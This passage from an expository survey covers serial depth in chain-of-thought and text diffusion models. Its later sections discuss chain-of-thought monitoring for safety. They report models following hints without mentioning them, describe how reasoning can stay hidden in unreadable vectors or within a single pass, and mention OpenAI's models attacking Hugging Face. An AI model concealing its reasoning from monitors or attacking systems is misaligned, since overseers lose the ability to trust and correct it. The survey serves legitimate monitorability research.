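The claims that denoising adds no serial depth and that it can do serial work are therefore both right, but they assume different things about which partly noisy states the network must handle accurately. If it must handle all of them, including one with no working in it, it must be able to solve the problem in one pass, so the extra steps add no depth. The whole computation can be deep, with each step easy, if the network only has to be accurate in the states it actually passes through. The video models that finished four frames before starting the next four had a fixed planner of this kind.

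The construction behind the third result uses about 100 million positions for an input of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 9,000. It needs the extra space to imitate, with two-way attention, a chain-of-thought model that attends only to earlier tokens. Svete and Sabharwal point out that a diffusion model with one-way attention doesn't need the extra space, so denoising itself isn't the cause.

Real samplers often fill the positions where the model is most confident. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a single model used this way can do the work of a separate planner and predictor. But they prove only that suitable weights exist, and they suspect that the planning in their constructions would be hard for transformers to learn because it depends on modular arithmetic.

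### Eight permutations in three rounds

An eight-move shell game shows what parallel filling can save. The first four moves below come from the earlier written-out example. Each combined move has the same effect as the two moves above it, applied in order.

| Round | Tokens filled in |
|---|---|
| Input | 23145, 23415, 51432, 21345, 12354, 32145, 13245, 54321 |
| 1 | 31425, 15432, 32154, 54231 |
| 2 | 35241, 45213 |
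| 3 | 41532 |

The last row turns ABCDE into DAECB, the same result as following the moves one at a time. Both methods take seven compositions, but the tree of pairs needs only three rounds. With N moves, a diffusion model writes N − 1 tokens in about log₂ N rounds. This fits another of Svete and Sabharwal's theorems, that masked diffusion can recognize any regular language in about log N steps with about N positions.

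A chain of thought can write the same tree, but it needs seven passes because each pass writes one token, so it can't send the four first-round products back to the first layer together. A deep network can combine several moves within a pass, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, a chain of about log N tokens is still too short to solve the S5 word problem.

Svete and Sabharwal's theorem rules out chains of logarithmic length for this kind of task, but it doesn't exclude chains of, say, (log N)² tokens. It therefore doesn't prove their stronger claim that chains need linearly many steps.

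The order of filling matters here too. Suppose the network can compose at most two moves per pass, and the sampler fills the seven positions one at a time in random order. Only one order in 63 fills every product after the two it depends on. For a list of seven running products, only one order in 5,040 works. A sampler that waits for confident predictions could solve this problem. At first, the network can confidently predict only the four pair products, so the sampler would fill those and leave the other three positions blank.

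No such tree is available for P-complete problems in general. Svete and Sabharwal give as examples the circuit value problem, linear programming, satisfiability of Horn clauses (rules of the form "if A and B, then C") and deciding whether a grammar given in the input can produce a given string. The last problem is easy to parallelize if the grammar is fixed.

Their claim that none of these problems benefits from parallel filling is slightly too strong. If NC ≠ P, no fixed power of log N steps is enough for every instance, but parallel filling still reduces the number of steps for a wide, shallow circuit. Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025) proved in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* that masked diffusion can evaluate a circuit of depth d in d steps. The circuit with a million gates in ten levels would take ten steps, but diffusion saves no steps if each gate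 depends on the output of the one before.

Each of those steps also takes more computation than a step in a chain, because plain masked diffusion recomputes every position, as a looped model does. For 1,024 shell-game moves, diffusion runs ten rounds over 2,047 positions, which is about 20,000 position updates, roughly ten times as many as a chain needs. The wait is still shorter, because a chain needs 1,023 passes in order instead of ten.

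### Space and the freedom to rewrite

Unlike ordinary generation, text diffusion can fill positions in any order and can fill several at once. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of order by comparing a diffusion model that fills one token per step, in any order, with a model that must go from left to right but has the same two-way attention and blank positions. The left-to-right model can do the same computation with a few more layers, by writing each token together with the position where it belongs. Choosing the order freely therefore adds no computing power by itself, and the advantage over a chain comes from filling several positions in one step.

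This speed requires many positions, though, because a filled token never changes in plain masked diffusion, so every intermediate result keeps its position. To imitate a parallel machine with P processors running for T steps, Yang and colleagues' construction uses about P × T positions, enough for all the machine's work. Conversely, a model with S positions can't solve problems that take a sequential machine much more than S³ steps.

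Letting the model blank out or overwrite old tokens removes this limit, much as PENCIL's erasing rule does for chains of thought. Jiang and colleagues show that a model with either ability needs space proportional to the circuit's width instead of its size. Yang and colleagues' model, which can also insert and delete positions, solved 99.28% of Sudoku puzzles after training on 100 examples. An ordinary diffusion model with about five times as many parameters, trained on 1.8 million examples, solved 89.49%, and a left-to-right model solved 87.18%. Backtracking helps in solving Sudoku, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of undoing a guess than for the value of parallel filling.

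### Tokens that have to agree

The circuit constructions avoid a problem that arises whenever a model makes free choices in parallel. Within a step, the sampler picks each token from its own probabilities, independently of the other tokens it picks. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-word blank for a city. If "New York" and "Mexico City" are equally likely, filling both words at once produces "New City" or "Mexico York" half the time. Filling one word first avoids this because the second word can then depend on it.

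The products in the shell game don't have this problem, because each has only one correct value once its inputs are known. Needing more steps to coordinate choices is therefore different from needing them for a long calculation. Kang and colleagues measure the need for coordination as the dependence between tokens, in bits, and prove that even a perfect model has at least that much error if it fills in all the tokens at once. The dependence is zero for replacing a specified name in a list and up to 1.44 bits for replacing one chosen at random, but for shuffling it grows without limit as the list gets longer.

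Shuffling often fails even when the model fills in only two names per step, because it picks them independently. With four names left, the two picks differ with probability 3/4, and with two left, with probability 1/2, so the chance of a valid shuffle of four names is 3/8. For twenty names it is about 18%. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model, on these tasks. When the model filled many positions at once, it still replaced a specified name reliably, but its shuffles got worse.

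The commercial diffusion model Mercury reversed lists of 5 to 20 names almost perfectly, but it failed to shuffle them more often as the lists got longer. Autoregressive models found shuffling easier than reversing.

Waiting until the model is confident helps only with some tasks. In a shuffle, no name has a high probability at any position while several names remain, so the sampler slows down to one token per step and succeeds. When one random name out of ten must be replaced, the model gives each original name a 90% probability of staying. A sampler with a threshold of 80% therefore fills all ten positions at once and replaces nothing. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced such errors in Kang and colleagues' tests, but it used eight times as many output tokens.

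### How many steps a correct sequence needs

*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of steps masked diffusion needs to generate text of length L depends on how one measures errors. For languages in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, a constant number of steps gives nearly optimal perplexity, a measure of how predictable the tokens are on average. But if the entire sequence has to be valid, some languages require a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to L. With too few steps, more than half of the generated sequences contain an error.

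A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose neighboring tokens constrain each other, and a model fills each of 512 tokens at a random one of 64 steps. Any two neighbors share a step with probability 1/64, so about eight of the 511 pairs do. If half of those clash, a text has about four errors on average. That barely changes the average over 512 tokens, but only about 2% of texts have no errors. With 512 steps, about one pair still shares a step.

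Feng and colleagues' experiments followed this pattern. On artificial languages with sequences of up to 512 tokens, about 64 steps were enough to match the perplexity of an autoregressive model. Sequence errors fell much more slowly, and some remained at 2,048 steps. They also tested a 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and its accuracy dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than tokens.

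The theorem assumes that positions are chosen at random and predictions are nearly perfect, the same two conditions that kept Svete and Sabharwal's first model within AC0. It doesn't cover samplers that choose positions based on content. It is also about generating random strings, where many outputs are valid, whereas Svete and Sabharwal's result on regular languages is about checking a given string, where only one answer is right.

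*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves that the error from filling in tokens in parallel is proportional to the total dependence between tokens divided by the number of steps. Text whose tokens depend only weakly on one another therefore needs few steps, while a long derivation full of free choices may need many.

### Block diffusion

Most current text diffusion models combine diffusion with autoregressive generation. In block diffusion, the model denoises one block of tokens at a time, from left to right. It stores the attention vectors of each finished block so it doesn't have to recompute them at every later step. With blocks of one token, this is autoregressive generation, and with a single block covering the whole text, it is pure diffusion. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, the default block size is 16 tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 in LLaDA and 256 in Google's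 DiffusionGemma.

Serial depth grows with the number of blocks. Generating n tokens in blocks of B, with s steps per block, takes about s × n/B sequential passes. At 12 steps per block of 256, a text of 1,024 tokens takes 48 passes, compared with 1,024 when generating one token at a time. If each token depends on the one before, each pass has to cover about 21 links of the chain. A deep network may manage that for shell-game moves, which combine in pairs. For a chain of logic gates, the one-pass method with two layers per gate would need about 42 layers.

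Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that makes such large jumps. Its developers started from the autoregressive model Gemma 4 and retrained it to denoise blocks. The noise consists of random tokens instead of blanks, so the model can revise any token until the block is finished. After each pass, the sampler keeps the tokens with the least uncertainty and replaces the rest with new random ones. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, explain that a vector for each position also passes to the next step, summarizing the tokens the model considered likely there. (This raises the question of how much computation goes unwritten between readable states.)

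Theorems about masked diffusion therefore don't apply directly to DiffusionGemma. But the same weights can also generate text one token at a time, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The scores below are percentages on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), with written reasoning switched on where the model offers a choice:

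| Model | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 19.7 | 1,479 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, autoregressive | 1 | 204 | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 1.4 | 303 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash (100B) | 4.6 | 375 | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| Nemotron Diffusion (14B) | 1.8 | 49 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 |
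| Mercury 2, high effort | Not reported | 600 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 |

The speeds were measured on different hardware, so only the first three rows are directly comparable. Gemma 4 writes more than one token per pass because a small helper model drafts tokens for it to check. DiffusionGemma writes about 20 tokens per pass but is only about seven times as fast as it is in autoregressive mode, because each pass takes longer. Once a processor serves more than about 32 users at a time, the autoregressive model produces more text in total.

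DiffusionGemma scored 15 points lower on AIME when it filled many tokens at once, but only 2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. On GSM8K the difference was 0.3 points (96.3% and 96.6%). Some of the loss came from shorter outputs. In diffusion mode the model averaged about 4,000 tokens on seven benchmarks, compared with 5,200, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that this prevents it from benefiting from longer reasoning. Mercury 2, another diffusion model, does well on hard mathematics, but its maker hasn't disclosed its size, and there is no autoregressive version to compare it with.

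Written reasoning still helps a model that fills in text a block at a time. Turning reasoning on raised DiffusionGemma's AIME score from 50.8% to 69.1%, and its use per problem rose from about 1,300 tokens and 91 passes to about 6,400 tokens and 391 passes. The extra passes allow more serial depth, but the extra text also gives the model more room to work in parallel, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the gain.

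The number of steps a block needs can also change with training. Before its last stage of training, DiffusionGemma kept improving as the limit rose to 192 steps per block, and with a limit of 48 it often repeated the same words. The last stage rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps. It raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points while increasing the tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20, so some of the earlier version's steps were evidently not essential to the calculation. Even so, Kuleshov and colleagues describe keeping quality high at fast generation speeds as an open problem, and note that nobody has yet trained a text diffusion model at the scale of the leading autoregressive ones.

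Google DeepMind gives one example in which a result seems to move backward through a block. The prompt asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 writes −1, works through the calculation and then corrects itself. DiffusionGemma also begins with −1, but changes it to −15 at the next step and later to the correct answer, −25. It finishes the text in five steps. The developers interpret this as the answer and the working informing each other while the model generates both. However, this is a single chosen example, and the model could also have reached −25 by refining its first estimate in later steps, without using the written working.

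## Whether trained models use the extra steps

It is also unclear whether a model uses the steps it writes in an ordinary chain of thought. Most of the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Even a model that can use a chain may have the answer to a given question before it writes the first step.

### Learning from answers and from steps

Much of the theory of learning with chain of thought uses a harder version of parity, in which only k of the n input bits affect the answer and the learner has to work out which ones from examples.

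Suppose the answer is the parity of 6 secret bits in a 20-bit input. Knowing five of the six doesn't help predict the answer, because the sixth flips it half the time. A nearly correct guess at which bits matter therefore predicts no better than a wrong one, and there are 38,760 possible sets of six. Learning is much easier with a chain of thought that lists the running parity after each secret bit. Each token is the previous token, flipped if one particular input bit is 1, so the learner can find that bit by checking 20 candidates.

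Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved this for a simplified transformer in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*. One layer can compute the function without a chain. But if the model is small and training makes a fixed number of passes over the data, the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone grows exponentially with k. With chains, about n examples are enough.

Their experiments support this: on 100-bit inputs, a one-layer model trained on chains learned the task for every k they tried between 20 and 100, but without chains, ten million examples weren't enough even for k = 4. Repeating the training examples can partly make up for missing steps. With 6 secret bits out of 20, most models trained on answers alone reached perfect accuracy after up to 1,000 passes over the same 10,000 examples, while models trained on chains needed five passes.

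Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, separated the effect of the labels from that of serial depth. They trained one-layer transformers on 64-bit inputs with 32 secret bits. One model ran on its own output 31 times in a row but trained only on the final answer. It had all the serial depth it needed and learned nothing. A model that also received the correct intermediate parities during training solved the problem. In theory, a single gradient update is enough in that case, given slightly more than n² examples for n-bit inputs. (The hint control in Li and colleagues' experiments was the reverse, with labels but no feedback.)

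A third model was trained on the intermediate parities but had to compute each one from its own earlier outputs. It failed because early mistakes caused errors in the later steps. It succeeded once Kim and Suzuki added a filter that switched off later steps until the earlier ones worked.

Parity is an extreme case, and how hard it is to learn depends on the training method. Gaussian elimination can find the secret bits from roughly as many examples as there are input bits. Gradient descent has difficulty because it averages over examples, and the averages contain almost no information about which bits are secret.

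More general results cover any fixed rule that produces one token at a time. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of training examples needed grows with the length T of the chain. It can grow in proportion to T if the examples show only the answers, but it grows at most like log T if they include the chains. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that with chains the number need not grow at all, as long as the class of possible rules has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class is).

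A visible chain of T tokens gives the learner T examples of the same one-step rule. If the tokens are binary and the chain is hidden, the learner may have to consider up to about 2ᵀ ways of getting from the question to the answer. Hiding the chain can also increase the computing time needed to learn the rule. Joshi and colleagues studied a simple rule that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. This rule can be learned from chains in polynomial time, but no method can learn it from answers alone in polynomial time, assuming that constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, which follows from common assumptions in cryptography.

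### When nobody supplies the steps

Reinforcement learning on final answers produces models that write long and useful chains, even though it looks like a hard way to teach them to do so. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied how this can happen in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, using a task much like the two-part network in the voting experiments. In their task, each part is a single path, and the model has to name the last point on the path that contains the starting point.

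If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer immediately for every input length. A single layer is enough if the model writes the points one by one. The model could also move back and forth for thousands of tokens before reaching the correct endpoint and earn the same reward.

The model still learns to take the direct route if enough training examples start near the end of a path, and it can then follow longer paths too. Without those easy examples, its behavior barely changes even after exponentially long training. This is probably because a nearly random model starting next to the end gets the reward more often when it steps forward, which reinforces that step. If it starts fifty points away, it reaches either end about equally often, so the reward carries little information about any single step.

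The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that their findings also hold for Qwen models trained on mathematics. A pretrained language model also starts with an advantage, because its training data already included many worked solutions.

### Rival explanations

There are at least three other accounts of why a chain helps, and each makes different predictions:

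| Explanation | When a chain should help | A result that serial depth doesn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| More serial depth | The answer takes more dependent steps than one pass allows | – |
| Recall of facts | The model has stored a fact but can't retrieve it directly | Gains on questions with nothing to work out |
| Pieces seen together | The question connects things that rarely appear together in training | No gain if training had shown them together |
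| Imitation of form | The question resembles worked solutions in training | Failure on new combinations of two easy steps |

Questions about a single fact test the recall explanation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, gave such questions to three models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised both accuracy and coverage over 100 attempts, and in one case coverage nearly doubled. Questions labeled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

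They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The share of questions it answered correctly in one attempt was:

| Reasoning | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated phrase | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own chain | 27.9% | 56.9% |

By this measure, empty text recovered most of the gain. One copy of the phrase helped less than many copies, so switching to reasoning mode can't fully explain the gain. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens get around the depth limit of a single pass. But a repeated phrase, like other filler, feeds no results back to the first layer, so it adds width rather than depth.

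The content of the chain mattered more for coverage. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain in coverage and worked much better than meaningless text of the same length. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal once the prompt contained the facts it had recalled about the other kings. This is good evidence that the chain helps through recall, although producing the list of facts may have taken several dependent steps.

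Recalling facts in a chain of thought can also mislead the model when those facts are false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains whose checked facts were all correct led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. A gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question.

### Pieces seen together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose that a chain of thought helps a model connect facts that seldom appear together. For example, an encyclopedia's page on France names its capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. To test this explanation, the researchers generated artificial worlds of 100 variables, some of which influenced others, and trained a ten-layer transformer on samples from each world. Most samples showed only a small cluster of related variables, and certain pairs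 never appeared together.

The model predicted one variable of such a pair from the other much better if it first wrote down the variables between them. Writing down unrelated variables didn't help. When the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once, chain of thought gave no clear advantage.

Serial depth doesn't explain this pattern, because the network was the same in every condition and only the training data changed. The chain broke an unfamiliar inference into familiar ones. Writing out steps also reduced the amount of training needed. A model that trained on complete samples and answered directly needed more than three times as much training to match one that trained on local clusters and wrote steps, even though the complete samples included the tested pairs.

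### Imitation

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues that a chain of thought makes a model imitate reasoning from its training, and that this imitation may be a sophisticated form of pattern matching. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with two operations on strings of letters. One shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN.

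Small models trained from scratch were perfect on combinations of operations they had seen. After training on three of the four two-step combinations, they got the full chain and answer right on the fourth only 0.01% of the time. In some tests they wrote the right steps and then a wrong answer. Two operations this simple don't need more serial depth than the models have, so the failure suggests imitation of the training data more than a lack of depth.

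The models recovered quickly, though, when new combinations made up just 0.015% of the data in further training. Training on only two operations also does little to make a model learn them as separate parts that it can recombine. Zhao and colleagues report the same general trend in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the near-total failure comes from very narrow training.

The fact that models still benefit from prompts with faulty examples is weaker evidence for imitation than it first appears. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), a model solved 15.4% of school math problems when the examples contained only answers, 39.5% when they contained invalid steps and 48.5% when they contained sound steps. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a varied set of harder tasks. But in the 2022 study, the chains the model wrote after invalid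 examples looked much like those it wrote after valid ones.

Training on faulty steps is a stricter test, because the model learns to write them. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports on transformers trained from scratch on problems whose solutions a program could check. Models trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Both did much better than models trained on solutions alone. Unrelated steps can't contain a problem's intermediate results, so the gain from training on them must have had another source, possibly the extra positions.

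Imitation can explain why a model writes intermediate steps, but the model can still use those steps for serial computation. A child who copies the layout of long addition from a textbook still has to work out each carry. Likewise, a model that learned from examples to write the arrangement after each swap in a shell game has to compute each new arrangement. The serial depth these steps add explains what they allow the model to compute.

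### Where chains help in practice

In 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues compared results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks, and very little elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps rather than planning them, and a separate program for solving symbolic problems did better than chain of thought.

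The serial-depth explanation predicts this pattern, since calculations have many steps that depend on earlier ones and most history exam questions don't. But mathematics also has the most worked solutions to imitate, so the pattern doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Newer reasoning models benefit from chain of thought on a wider range of tasks than Sprague's survey would suggest. Gekhman and colleagues measured some of these gains, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning let models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the single facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was at most about 20%. The improvement therefore comes mostly from better access to stored knowledge, and long calculations contribute little.

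### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Another way to test whether a model uses its chain is to alter the chain. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short or inserted mistakes, then had the model answer. The effect depended heavily on the task. The model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly elementary science questions.

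That difference fits the depth explanation, because one pass is more likely to be enough for a science question than for several steps of algebra. It also shows that a model can write a sensible chain of thought that has little effect on its answer.

Inserting a mistake into a model's chain of thought can't establish, for a single question, whether the model used or needed the chain. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the chain and corrected the mistake. If the answer changes, the model may have followed the chain even though it could have answered correctly without it.

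A more informative test changes one intermediate result and checks whether the model gives the wrong answer that follows from the change. In the chain for 17 × 24, the model adds 340 and 68 to get 408. If someone changes 340 to 350 and the model answers 418, it has used the altered number. If it still answers 408, it has recovered the right value some other way. An answer of 418 shows only that the model uses the chain when it has one. A separate test is needed to show whether the model can answer correctly without one.

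### The dispute over long puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size the models also began to write less, although they had not reached their length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

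A widely shared reply by Alex Lawsen, written with the help of Claude, made several objections. A tower of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so a list for 15 disks has at least 32,767 moves and may not fit within the output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of travelers, but the models' failures on them still counted. The models did well when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Hanoi moves instead of the list itself. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke, but the objection about impossible puzzles is correct.

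The output limit explains only some of the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is too low to list the 8,191 moves needed for 13 disks. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, which take 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens.

Small random errors could explain much of the collapse. If errors are independent and a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will solve a ten-disk puzzle without a mistake about 36% of the time, and a 15-disk puzzle almost never. But random errors don't explain why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles. They may have stopped listing the moves.

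The Hanoi results are poor evidence about serial depth in any case, because each move in the shortest solution can be computed without working out the earlier ones. The disk to move, counting from the smallest, is one more than the number of zeros at the end of the move number in binary. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. A similar formula gives the pegs. The puzzle takes so many tokens because its answer is long.

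### Why a necessary chain can be incomplete

A chain adds serial depth only if its tokens carry results from one pass to the next, but people don't have to understand those tokens. Li and colleagues' construction calculates with a string of 0s and 1s. A model could also follow a shell game with 120 possible arrangements by using an invented word for each one. Deleting those words would ruin its answer, but a reader who didn't know what they meant couldn't follow the calculation.

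Chains of thought in plain English also leave out part of the model's computation, because only the chosen token from each pass appears in the text. The line "17 × 20 is 340" records a result the model may need, but it doesn't show why the model split up the problem that way or whether it had already settled on an answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Following a hint takes little computation, so the models could do it without writing it down.

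*Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) argues that if models need written steps to solve hard problems, they will have trouble hiding their reasoning. This argument is most plausible for the intermediate results of a long calculation, which have to appear in the text in some form. A hint or a bias can influence the answer within a single forward pass and leave no trace in the chain, which limits what a reader can learn from it.

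## How much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases a safety argument on the need to write out long calculations. If a task takes more dependent steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to write down some of its intermediate results. Models learn to write from human text, so people can probably read at least part of what the model writes. A monitor, usually another AI model, can then read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehavior.

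Investigators already rely on reading chains of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said it was one of the only ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*).

The argument depends on how much serial reasoning a model can do between one written token and the next. Theorems about TC0 describe how depth grows with input length, so they don't give that amount for any particular model.

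### Counting the steps between readable results

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a readable intermediate result. Counting layers is simpler but less precise, because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer, and an attention layer takes more steps than a normalization.

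They instead translate the network into a circuit. Each gate does one basic operation, such as adding two numbers or applying relu to one. Someone then marks the values that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between marked values, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. (The size limit rules out giant lookup tables, as in the theory of circuits.)

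Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound. Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer:** multiply the input by a weight (1 step) and apply relu (1), for a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** multiply four values by weights (1), add the four products in pairs (2) and apply relu (1), for a depth of 4.
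- **Output:** multiply four values by weights (1) and add the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Sums contribute most of the depth in large models, because adding up 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, with T tokens of context, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand:

| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum context length |
|---|---|---|
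| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the context adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound and 20 to the largest's. The smallest model has 26 layers, so its bound is about 170 steps per layer. These are arithmetic steps, and adding up one list may take a dozen of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than theirs.

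### How the bound grows

A model's design affects its opaque serial depth far more than its size does. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the width of the vectors and T the number of tokens. The last column is for a model with 96 layers and 32,768 tokens, and counts only moves between layers or positions.

| Architecture | Growth of the upper bound | Longest unreadable route |
|---|---|---|
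| Transformer that writes readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 96 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 32,864 |
| Continuous thought | L × T × (log T + log D) | 3,145,728 |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D | – |

In a recurrent network, a result can move up a layer or on to the next token, so serial depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With continuous thought, the result can also return to the first layer without becoming text, so depth grows with the product of the two. A memory of stored vectors removes this limit, because a model can read an old result, work on it and store it again any number of times. The second row assumes that the recurrent updates can't be computed in parallel. Linear models such as Mamba can compute theirs in parallel, so their depth is much lower.

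Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, tend to be shallower than ordinary ones. Their program gave bounds of 4,096 for such a model with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the first model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains much of the difference. In later calculations by Engels and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 had a bound of 21,235, well above the 13,750 for a slightly larger ordinary version.

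### Whether DiffusionGemma's working is readable

This calculation depends on which values count as readable, which is hard to decide for DiffusionGemma. The model passes a draft of the block and a vector for each position from one denoising step to the next. Each of these vectors is an average of the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the result is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog".

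Engels and colleagues calculated the bound under two assumptions. If nobody can read what passes between steps, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the bound for the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times the Gemma bound. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps per block, but the model usually takes 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

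To test which case is closer to the truth, they first removed information from the vectors by keeping the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position and making all the others equal. Scores in programming, mathematics and science stayed the same when they kept only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%.

They then checked what the remaining tokens were, using 800 real user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens above the 3% threshold were identical or similar in meaning to a token in the final text at that position or within ten places of it. The vectors therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the final text. Many of the top eight tokens fit none of these categories, especially in late steps, when the model was almost certain of one token and the other seven were close to noise.

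This evidence favors the lower figure but doesn't establish it. The reduced vectors still contained the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which a model could use to store information that a list of words doesn't show. The definition of a match was also broad, allowing around a thousand tokens at each position.

Some intermediate results also disappear before the text is finished. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw every draft could follow this, but the final text doesn't contain the digit the calculation used.

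DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In one type of test, researchers change a prompt in a way that affects the model's behavior, and a monitor has to detect that effect from what the model writes. But most of DiffusionGemma's answers filled many blocks, and it writes blocks in order like any other language model. The tests are therefore weak evidence about what a monitor could miss within a single block.

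### A rule that developers can apply before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule for what counts as readable. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and call their version NLS depth. An output counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
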